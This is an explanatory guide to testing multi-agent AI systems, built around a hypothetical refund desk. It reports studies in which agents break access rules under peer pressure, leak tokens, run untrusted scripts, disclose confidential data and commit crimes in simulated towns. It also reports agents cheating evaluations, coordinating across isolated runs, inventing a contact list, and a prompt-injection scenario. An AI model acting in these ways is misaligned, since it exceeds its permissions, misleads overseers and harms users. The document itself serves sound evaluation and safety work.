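A test on a single claim takes minutes, and the next one usually starts with an empty case file. The real desk's notes accumulate, and its agents read one another's work for months. Some failures need that time to develop. A bad habit can spread from one agent to the next, or agents can conform to the majority. Behaviour can also drift a little each week as old notes shape new decisions. A group can cope with a growing problem for a while, then change suddenly once the problem passes a threshold. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a growing body of research on groups of agents in longer and more open-ended settings.

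### How a bad tip spreads

Suppose a chain of shops runs several hundred copies of the refund desk, and the payments agents send each other tips. One of them starts telling others that regular customers don't need the supervisor's approval. Every agent that adopts the tip messages six others, and each recipient adopts it 20% of the time. The first agent therefore leads to an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new adopters, those lead to 1.2² = 1.44 more, and the tenth round adds about 6.2. By then around 32 agents have adopted the tip, and the number is still growing.

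With four contacts instead of six, each case leads to an average of only 0.8 new ones, so the tip dies out. The average total number of cases, counting the first agent, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The agents are equally gullible in both versions, so a test of how one agent responds to the tip would give the same result for both.

Luck matters a great deal at the start. Let *q* be the chance that the tip eventually dies out when each agent has six contacts. For that to happen, each contact must either reject the tip (80%) or adopt it and start a chain that dies out too (20% × *q*), so

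q = (0.8 + 0.2q)⁶.

The relevant solution is about 0.63, so a tester who planted the tip once would see it disappear about five times out of eight. In the other three, it could reach a large part of the chain.

The calculation also needs a good estimate of the adoption rate. If 20 of 100 planted tips succeed, the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. With six contacts, each case would lead to between 0.8 and 1.7 new cases, so the tester still doesn't know whether the tip would spread. If 200 of 1,000 succeed, the range of new cases narrows to between 1.06 and 1.36.

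All this assumes that every message reaches an agent that hasn't seen the tip, that each agent passes it on once, and that none drops it later. In a real group, new recipients run out. If agents choose their contacts at random, growth stops when one agent in six has adopted the tip, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If seven agents only message each other, the tip can't spread beyond them. The model also assumes that an agent is no more likely to adopt the tip after seeing many colleagues adopt it, but there is now some evidence against that.

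### Check Point's test of peer pressure

Check Point, a security company, asked an agent to write a report but forbade it from opening a folder that contained a file it needed. The agent could obey only by saying that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. The company had scripted all their messages, so it could change one thing at a time and repeat each condition hundreds of times. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) reports the share of runs in which the agent opened the folder. The baseline rate differed between series of runs, so each result should be compared with the baseline for its own series.

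| What the teammates did | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the cost | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One promised to obey, then opened the folder | 33% | 48% |
| Four promised to obey, then opened it | 44% | 74% |
| Eight promised to obey, then opened it | 44% | 98% |

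The agent became more obedient when it heard arguments for a violation, and less obedient when teammates changed their own behaviour without asking for anything. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal in teammates' behaviour may look like new information, whereas an argument is easier to recognise as pressure.

Reversals also seem to reinforce each other. The agent obeyed in 56% of runs with no reversals, 26% with four and 2% with eight. If the second four reversals had cut obedience by the same proportion as the first four, the agent would still have obeyed in about 12% of runs. A model of spread that assumes a fixed adoption rate would therefore underestimate how fast rule-breaking takes over once several agents have started. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones, which makes such a chain reaction more plausible.

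The influence was visible only in the comparison between conditions, not in the agent's own account. In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate, and in about 90% of them it gave no explanation.

The 98% figure may not be typical, because Check Point tuned the scenario so that the agent would start out undecided, when a small push has the most effect. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs might barely react to its teammates. The company also tested only one model in one scenario, and it sells software for controlling agents.

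Direct pressure can also work. In an AE Studio test, 24 agents on a forum offered to help the tested agent with a software bug, but demanded a secret token and asked it to run an untrusted script. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* reports that tested agents posted the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on an ordinary help forum. This report is second-hand, and because the demand came with an offer of help, the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from the number of agents.

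Pressures can also combine in unexpected ways. The Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), in *Urged to "get approval later", AI agents disclose confidential information*, reports an experiment in which researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill and elsewhere gave six models a total of 3,360 tasks in 16 work settings. The settings differed in whether colleagues urged shortcuts, the agent remembered past exceptions, and a superior ordered it to act first and get approval later. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of tasks with none of these pressures, 60.1% with two, and 50.3% with all three, so testing only with all three would have missed the highest of these rates.

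### Why a small change can tip a whole group

Suppose each of ten payments agents will skip the price check once it has seen enough other agents skip it. One needs no example, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to nine. The first agent skips the check, which sets off the next, until all ten skip it. If the agent that needed one example needs two instead, only the first agent skips the check, because the others all need at least two examples.

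The average number of examples an agent needs has risen from 4.5 to 4.6. Testing the agents separately would hardly reveal the difference, yet every agent in one group skips the check, while only one does in the other.

To look for a threshold like this, the evaluator can plant one misbehaving agent, then two, then three, with many runs at each step. Removing the planted agents afterwards is also useful, because the group may not go back to normal if the other agents have written the shortcut into their notes.

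### When a team ignores its expert

Conformity can do harm even when nobody breaks a rule. Suppose three agents discuss a $900 claim. One has read a fraud report and wants to pay nothing, while the others want to pay in full. They compromise on $450, which is wrong whether the claim is fraudulent or valid, and is small enough not to need a supervisor's review.

Anthropic's study of agent teams had to score proposals by judgement, but *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues from Stanford, Emory and Apple, 2026) used tasks with known answers. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one task, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon, and only one agent in each team received NASA's expert information. The team's ranking error was about 79% higher than that agent's own error. Telling the team which agent was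 the expert made no real difference, with the team's error 82% higher.

The gap grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents. It was also larger when non-experts proposed more middle positions (a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task). But averaging also seemed to protect teams from sabotage, since the result hardly suffered when one agent was told to sabotage the ranking. A change that makes agents defer to an expert could therefore also make them more vulnerable to an impostor, so a tester should try the team with a real expert and with an impostor.

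These tasks used small, older models. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who was most expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
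| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The paper's main result is that teams fall short of their best member by up to 41.1%. That figure, (47.5 − 28)/47.5, compares the ordinary team with the last column, where the "best member" can be a different model for every question. No real model achieves that score, and luck raises it. If four agents guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time.

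Ordinary teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, a gap too small to matter with 100 questions, and were clearly worse only on MATH-500. Teams that were told which model was most expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five, but a working system would rarely have that information.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) is more favorable to teams, though it concludes that the evidence is mixed. Teams tend to help when a job splits into independent parts, but can do worse when each step depends on the last, as most steps at the refund desk do.

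### Choices in a simulation

Check Point scripted the teammates, and Pappu and colleagues stopped after four rounds. To see drift, the evaluator has to let real agents react to each other for much longer, usually in a simulation. The simulation's design determines which failures can appear.

| Choice | What it affects | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Whether a majority can form, and how far a habit can spread | One desk of three agents, or fifty desks |
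| Who can message whom | How many agents one case can reach | Tips stay within a desk, or travel between desks |
| Memory | Whether last month's exceptions shape today's decisions | Agents keep the case file, or lose it every night |
| Duration | Whether slow effects have time to build up | One day of claims, or three months |
| Mix of models | Whether agents share blind spots or bring different habits | One model for every agent, or several |
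| Outside events | Whether two runs face the same conditions | Live news, or a recorded month of emails |
| Number of runs | Whether luck could explain a difference | One run of each version, or twenty |

Longer runs cost more, so a fixed budget allows fewer of them. Many short runs are better for estimating how often a tip catches on, but they can't reveal a habit that takes two months to form.

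To check for drift, the shop could save a copy of the simulated desk at the end of each week and give every copy the same 100 test claims. This keeps the test claims out of the notes that the main simulation carries forward. If unapproved payments rise from 1% in the first week to 8% in the twelfth, the desk's behavior has changed. The shop can then repeat the simulation with the case file wiped every night. If the rise disappears, stored notes probably caused it.

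### Emergence AI's simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate simulation by the company Emergence AI. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. They keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships. They must act to get energy or die, and they can change the town's rules if 70% of voters agree. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

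The company ran five such towns for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model, and the agents in the fifth used a mix of models. The table combines the paper's survival figures with the crime counts from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own summary.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
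| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 |

Crime totals are hard to compare between towns because agents that die early have less time to commit crimes. Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both had about 4.6 per agent per day if all ten Grok agents lived for four days. GPT-5-mini's town had almost no crime, but all its agents died. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died, since the company's summary shows that the count levelled off when they did.

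Claude's town may have had a different problem, which is that its agents approved proposals without real debate. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a sign of this problem.

The most relevant finding for evaluators is that Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own but committed some in the mixed town. Emergence AI suggests that they learned bad norms from their neighbours. They may instead have been short of energy or retaliating against agents that robbed them. Their roles could also matter, because Claude ran only some of the agents in the mixed town. A narrower test would put one Claude agent in a town of nine Gemini agents, give it the same role it had in the Claude town, and run both towns many times.

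Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the overall pattern was consistent, although the numbers varied. But their figures come from one "representative" run of each town. Like the cases from the two-week exercise with six agents, one run shows what can happen but not how often. A run with ten agents is still one experiment, because one fire or one bad vote can affect all of them. If a town collapses in its only run, the 95% interval for its chance of collapse is 2.5% to 100%. Five collapses in five runs would raise the lower end to 48%, and ten in ten would raise it to 69%.

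The same problem affects the company's claim that agent societies hit "tipping points", at which coordination either takes hold or collapses. The Gemini agents' crimes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, and the mixed town ended with three survivors, which is neither success nor total collapse. To establish a threshold, the company would have to vary one condition, such as the supply of energy, and find a narrow range where the outcome changes. Emergence AI says it is not making causal claims about the models.

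Repeated runs count as separate evidence only if nothing passes between them. Evaluators need to check that the runs are isolated, because supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated during an evaluation in July 2026, as Laurmaa recounts.

### Measuring coordination without reading transcripts

Fifteen days of messages are a lot to read, and agents may not mention what influenced them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) instead looks for coordination in the agents' actions. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

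Suppose two agents each flag a claim as good or bad, and the evaluator wants to predict whether the desk pays. If the agents always agree and the desk follows them, either flag is enough, so their information is redundant. If the desk follows only one agent, that agent's information is unique. Now suppose each agent flags at random and the desk pays exactly when the flags differ. Either flag alone reveals nothing, but the two together settle the matter. That information is synergistic. The total splits into four parts:

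I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic,

where X₁ and X₂ are the flags and Y is the desk's decision. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome. Perfect copies can supply only redundant information, so this helps to separate coordination from the similarity that comes with a shared model or prompt. It is a different standard from the tester's, however. Ten copies with the same blind spot could produce a failure that no component test had found, without any synergy.

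Riedl tried the method on a guessing game. Each agent picks a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't message each other and aren't told how many others there are. After each round, the only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low. If all of them respond the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so they do better if some adjust a lot and others a little.

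In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten. A third had plain instructions, a third also gave each agent a personality, and a third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his tests computes

score = I(group's error now; group's error next round) − Σ I(agent k's guess now; group's error next round).

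A positive score means the group's total predicts its own future better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added up. Scores can be positive by chance, so Riedl compared them with scores from scrambled data. One kind of scrambling mixes up which agent made which guess, which destroys any stable roles. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, so each agent keeps its own pattern but no longer lines up with the rest. Agents can also move together because they all receive the feedback "too high", so he repeated the analysis after removing the trend over time, and against a baseline with no synergy between agents.

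Pooling all the groups gave very strong evidence of coordination. But when groups were tested individually, only about 3.5% of results passed the usual significance test, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The pooled result can still be sound if many groups narrowly missed the cut-off, but the test can't be used to decide whether a particular group is coordinating.

Coordination didn't guarantee success either. The success rate was about the same under all three sets of instructions, although three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error only when the agents had been told to think about each other. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles. These results come from one simple game.

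A low score can also be misleading. If ten identical agents each have the same half bit of information about the next total, the formula subtracts five bits, and the score may be negative even though the agents are perfectly synchronized. A team worried about shared blind spots should therefore also measure redundancy.

The refund desk could apply the method to the value of refunds each agent approves per hour. But short records bias these estimates upwards, so a week of data might show coordination where there is none. The shop could run the same calculation on scrambled data to roughly estimate how large a score can arise by chance alone.

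## Reporting the results and deciding when to test again

Suppose the shop has repaired the refund desk, sent it 300 test claims and seen no unapproved refund above $500. The owner still can't guarantee that the desk is safe. CSET warns that a red-team result is only a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions, though people often treat it as a guarantee. A test report should describe those conditions in enough detail for a reader to tell whether they still hold.

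### What a test report needs to state

The shop's report might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry for the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model's exact version, and a dated copy of each agent's instructions |
| Configuration | Three agents in a chain, with an empty case file at the start of each run |
| Permissions | The payments agent can send $500 per order, and every agent can edit the case file |
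| People | One experienced supervisor with 50 requests a day, who knew that some were tests |
| Runs | 300 runs with 300 different emails and no failures, plus five discarded runs |
| Scoring | Amounts from the payment service's records, and 40 transcripts that a person read |
| Not tested | Emails in other languages, stolen passwords, a dishonest supervisor |

Some of these entries limit the result more than they seem to. For example, a test run with an empty case file can't show how the desk behaves after three months of notes. The report also needs to give a reason for each discarded run, because testers can get a clean result from any system by discarding runs after they see the wrong payment.

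Someone has to read transcripts because agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations, as NIST and other evaluators have found. An agent at the refund desk might find the list of test customers and send all their claims to the supervisor. It would pass every run but still mishandle a real customer's split claim.

The report should also separate rates, such as "The desk overpaid in 3 of 200 runs", from single cases, such as "A tester once got another customer's address". One failed attempt to trick the supervisor by phone is even weaker evidence, because the next caller may be more convincing.

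*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting eight scores from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), each with a range of uncertainty. The scores are kept separate because a system with a 0 for safety and a 4 for everything else would average 3.5, which looks close to excellent. Evaluators mark anything they couldn't measure as "not applicable" instead of giving it a zero. If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety score is 0 regardless of its other safety results. That threshold is far too lenient for an agent that sends money. Raza and colleagues have not yet tried the framework on working systems.

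### How much a clean result shows

Let *p* be the desk's true failure rate. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For a chain of shops that handles 100,000 cases a month, that result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures a month. Lowering the bound to ten failures a month would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

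If the shop knows which kind of claim is likely to fail, it can run fewer tests by sampling that kind separately. Suppose 1% of claims are split claims, and the desk gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 300 claims has about a 5% chance of containing no split claims, so it could miss the problem. If the shop instead tests 300 split claims and sees no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate is 1%. The chain gets about 1,000 split claims a month, so at most about ten would fail. The other 99% of claims still need their own test.

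The bound also depends on whether the runs are independent and how many failures the scoring catches. If the testers send 30 emails ten times each, and the desk always handles the same email the same way, they effectively have 30 runs and a bound of nearly 10%. If the scoring catches only half of all failures, the bound for 300 runs doubles to 2%.

Real customers may also differ from test customers. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the test found no failures, multiplying the rate would still give zero, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound. A factor of three would raise it from 1% to 3%. The size of the factor is a judgement, and the report should give the reasons for it.

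The bound applies only to the configuration that was tested. Reid and colleagues say that a reworded prompt or a new tool effectively creates a different agent. After such a change, the old result is still a reason to expect similar behaviour, but the shop can't quote the 1% bound again until it has rerun the test.

### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Many of a red team's findings are single cases, but the shop can often turn them into automated tests. Suppose a tester emails the desk a split claim and gets $900. The shop saves the order and the test customer, writes 50 variations with different wording, timing or numbers of items, and runs them after every change. It can then track how often the desk fails.

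The red team can also get new ideas from the repeated tests. If the desk fails only when two emails arrive within a minute, the testers should look for other ways to make requests arrive together. CSET suggests measuring how much the wording of a successful attack has to change to get past a newer version's safeguards. If changing three words is enough, the developers may have blocked a phrase without fixing the weakness behind it.

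Fixed tests become less useful when developers tune the system to pass them, so the shop should hide some test variations from whoever maintains the agents. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it keeps hidden, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The two methods have different strengths:

| | Benchmark of a single model | Red teaming of the whole system |
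|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Many examples of failures that somebody has already defined | Fewer examples, but they can include unknown failures and failures between components |
| Cost | Hard to design, cheap to rerun | Skilled people and a safe copy of the system for every exercise |
| Repeatability | High, with the same tasks and scoring after each update | Low until somebody turns the findings into fixed tests |
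| Comparability | Good between models tested under the same settings | Poor, because teams differ in skill, goals and effort |
| Realism | Low, with no customers, colleagues or old notes | Higher, but limited by the sandbox and the rules of engagement |

Fixed tests of the whole system fall in between. They are repeatable, but they cost more than a model benchmark because every run involves several agents and results vary between runs. The shop could use benchmarks to choose a model, run its fixed system tests before each release, and bring in a red team when the design changes.

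### From a sandbox to a limited release

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 framework by Reid's group at the Gradient Institute in Australia, covers agents that deal with other organisations' agents. It recommends starting in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, with few agents and few permitted actions, and adding more as the testers gain confidence in the controls.

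Evaluators should also introduce faults on purpose. At the refund desk, they could switch off the records agent, delay the payment service's confirmation, or make two tools give contradictory answers. They would then check whether the desk contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

In their earlier guide, Reid and colleagues divide testing into four stages: simple simulations, a realistic sandbox, a small pilot, and full release with monitoring. The refund desk's pilot might cover 2% of customers and refunds of up to $50, with a person checking every payment. Reid and colleagues warn that close supervision during a pilot can hide problems that appear when supervision is reduced. The shop could therefore reduce the checks gradually, from every payment to one in five, then one in fifty.

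When results differ between stages, the shop needs to explain why before it moves on. Suppose the sandbox produced no failures in 300 runs and the pilot produced six in 200. If the true rate were 1%, six or more failures in 200 runs would happen less than 2% of the time. The sandbox probably left out something real customers do.

Staged testing may also make it easier to approve general-purpose agents. Risk assessors usually want a full list of what a system might do, and nobody can write one for such an agent. *Risks and Controls* suggests that organisations might treat the agent like an apprentice, who gets more responsibility as evidence of good work accumulates. The comparison is imperfect because an agent can't be held accountable for its mistakes, so a person has to be accountable for them.

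### Changes that call for a new test

Rerunning everything after each small edit would be too expensive for most shops. The kind of change suggests where to start:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to rerun first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new version summarises or splits claims differently | Component benchmarks, then the fixed system tests |
| Tool | The tool opens a new route to the payment service | Attacks whose route could include the tool |
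| Permission | The same mistake can do more damage | Claims around the new limit |
| Membership | A new agent misleads the others or trusts them too much | Handoffs, including some in which the new agent misbehaves |
| User group | New customers write and behave differently | Tests with those customers |

Permissions can also change during a job. In an invented example from *Risks and Controls*, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through a several-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new one. A test in which the limit never changes would miss this failure.

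The user group can change without any decision by the shop. Customers may start using their own AI agents to write to the refund desk, and the shop can't reliably make them disclose it. A desk that passed its tests with human customers would then be negotiating with software that can send a hundred emails overnight.

If a language model scores the runs, Reid and colleagues recommend comparing its scores with human scores again whenever that judge or any meaningful part of the system changes. Otherwise, an apparent improvement in the desk might come from a more lenient judge.

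### Watching for drift

Some changes have no obvious date, so the shop also has to monitor the desk after launch. *Risks and Controls* recommends measuring an agent against a fixed internal baseline and, separately, updating the test environment to match current conditions. If the desk still fails on 1% of the original test claims but fails on 6% of claims modelled on this month's emails, the difference is probably due to a change in its customers rather than in the desk itself.

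For the refund desk, useful measures include the total paid on each order and the share of emails that become several requests. The framework's suggested measures for the supervisor are how long requests wait, how long she spends on each, how often she overrules the agents and how many planted errors she catches. If she starts rejecting fewer requests, the planted errors help to show whether she has stopped checking.

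Shared records need monitoring as well. *Risks and Controls* describes a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A record of who created each file, and from what evidence, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

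### When several firms own the parts

Each finding in the test report should name the firm that can fix the cause and the firm that can limit the damage until then. The shop might rent its intake agent from a company that uses another company's model, and send money through a third company's payment service. If the intake agent splits claims, the shop may be unable to change how the agent writes requests. The shop can report the problem to the agent's supplier and, in the meantime, ask the payment service to enforce a limit per order.

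*Risks and Controls* sorts systems by how much governance their agents share. An organisation that governs every agent can make all the changes itself. When several organisations work under a shared agreement, they have to put some controls in the contract or the common infrastructure. In an open environment, agents deal with unknown parties under no shared rules, so each organisation can only protect its own side and treat everyone else as a possible attacker.

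Even finding the cause is hard when each firm logs only what happens in its own systems. The framework proposes shared identities for agents, plus records that each firm signs for its own agents' actions. Signing stops a firm from quietly changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

No single firm can test the whole system. A contract can require all the firms to test together in a shared sandbox. This could reveal, for example, that the intake agent's supplier uses "approved" to mean that a claim is valid, while the payment service takes it to mean that a person has authorised the payment. If the other firms won't take part, the shop can build imitations of their agents, but it would probably build in its own understanding of "approved" and miss the problem.

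### Telling others about a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, somebody who finds a flaw first tells the people who can fix it, then publishes the details after they have had time to do so. Software security has long worked this way, but the practice is less settled in AI. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers that do accept reports mostly demand broad confidentiality agreements and grade the reports by unpublished criteria. The article proposes public reporting channels now and, later, an independent clearinghouse to assess reports and pass them to everyone affected.

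A flaw can affect many companies' products, but the person who finds it may report it to only one of them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source tool meant to send one report to several organisations. The team developed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations. It is still a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations, so it isn't yet evidence that shared reports get flaws fixed sooner.

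A customer who discovers that split claims avoid review can tell the shop, but every other shop that rents the same intake agent may have the same weakness, and only the supplier knows who those shops are. *Risks and Controls* recommends agreements that require firms in a shared system to report incidents to one another. The shop could ask for a similar clause in its contract with the supplier.

Public incident databases fill little of this gap. They mostly contain failures that harmed someone and became news, and firms tend not to disclose the subtler ones they find internally. Once the repair is in place, the shop could help by publishing how the split claim worked.

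### What official guidance asks for

By late 2026, the US government had published guidance on parts of this work, all of it voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January that covers models and agents but is limited to automated benchmark tests. NIST expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. A July document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red teaming and refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems of testing agents. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework focuses on an organisation's own goals, which makes it closer to an assessment of a whole system.

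Guidance on incidents has developed faster. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, lists ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include testing the monitors, checking containment before agents resume work, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that organisations should start or resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk.

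The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that breaks the operator's limits. National Law Review points out that actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. If a fraudster hid an instruction in the courier's tracking page and the desk paid him, the shop would lose the same money, but the payment would not count as a control incident. It is also unclear whether the split claim counts, because the intake agent was told to list every item. A shop that logged only control incidents would miss some of its most expensive failures.

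Parnes (2026) argues in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices cover contact with affected parties, but an organisation can ignore the practices without penalty. NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop wanted clear responsibilities across suppliers. The shop needs the same clarity when its intake agent belongs to someone else.

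A third line of work concerns agent identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that somebody can revoke. The system should also record its actions in a log that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

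The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Raza and colleagues list its duties as documentation, transparency, model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk management, cybersecurity and incident reporting, with additional duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The duties depend on the kind of system and the firm's role, and they take effect in stages, so each firm has to check which apply to it. Raza and colleagues link their eight scores to the Act, but they say their framework doesn't replace a legal assessment of whether a system complies.
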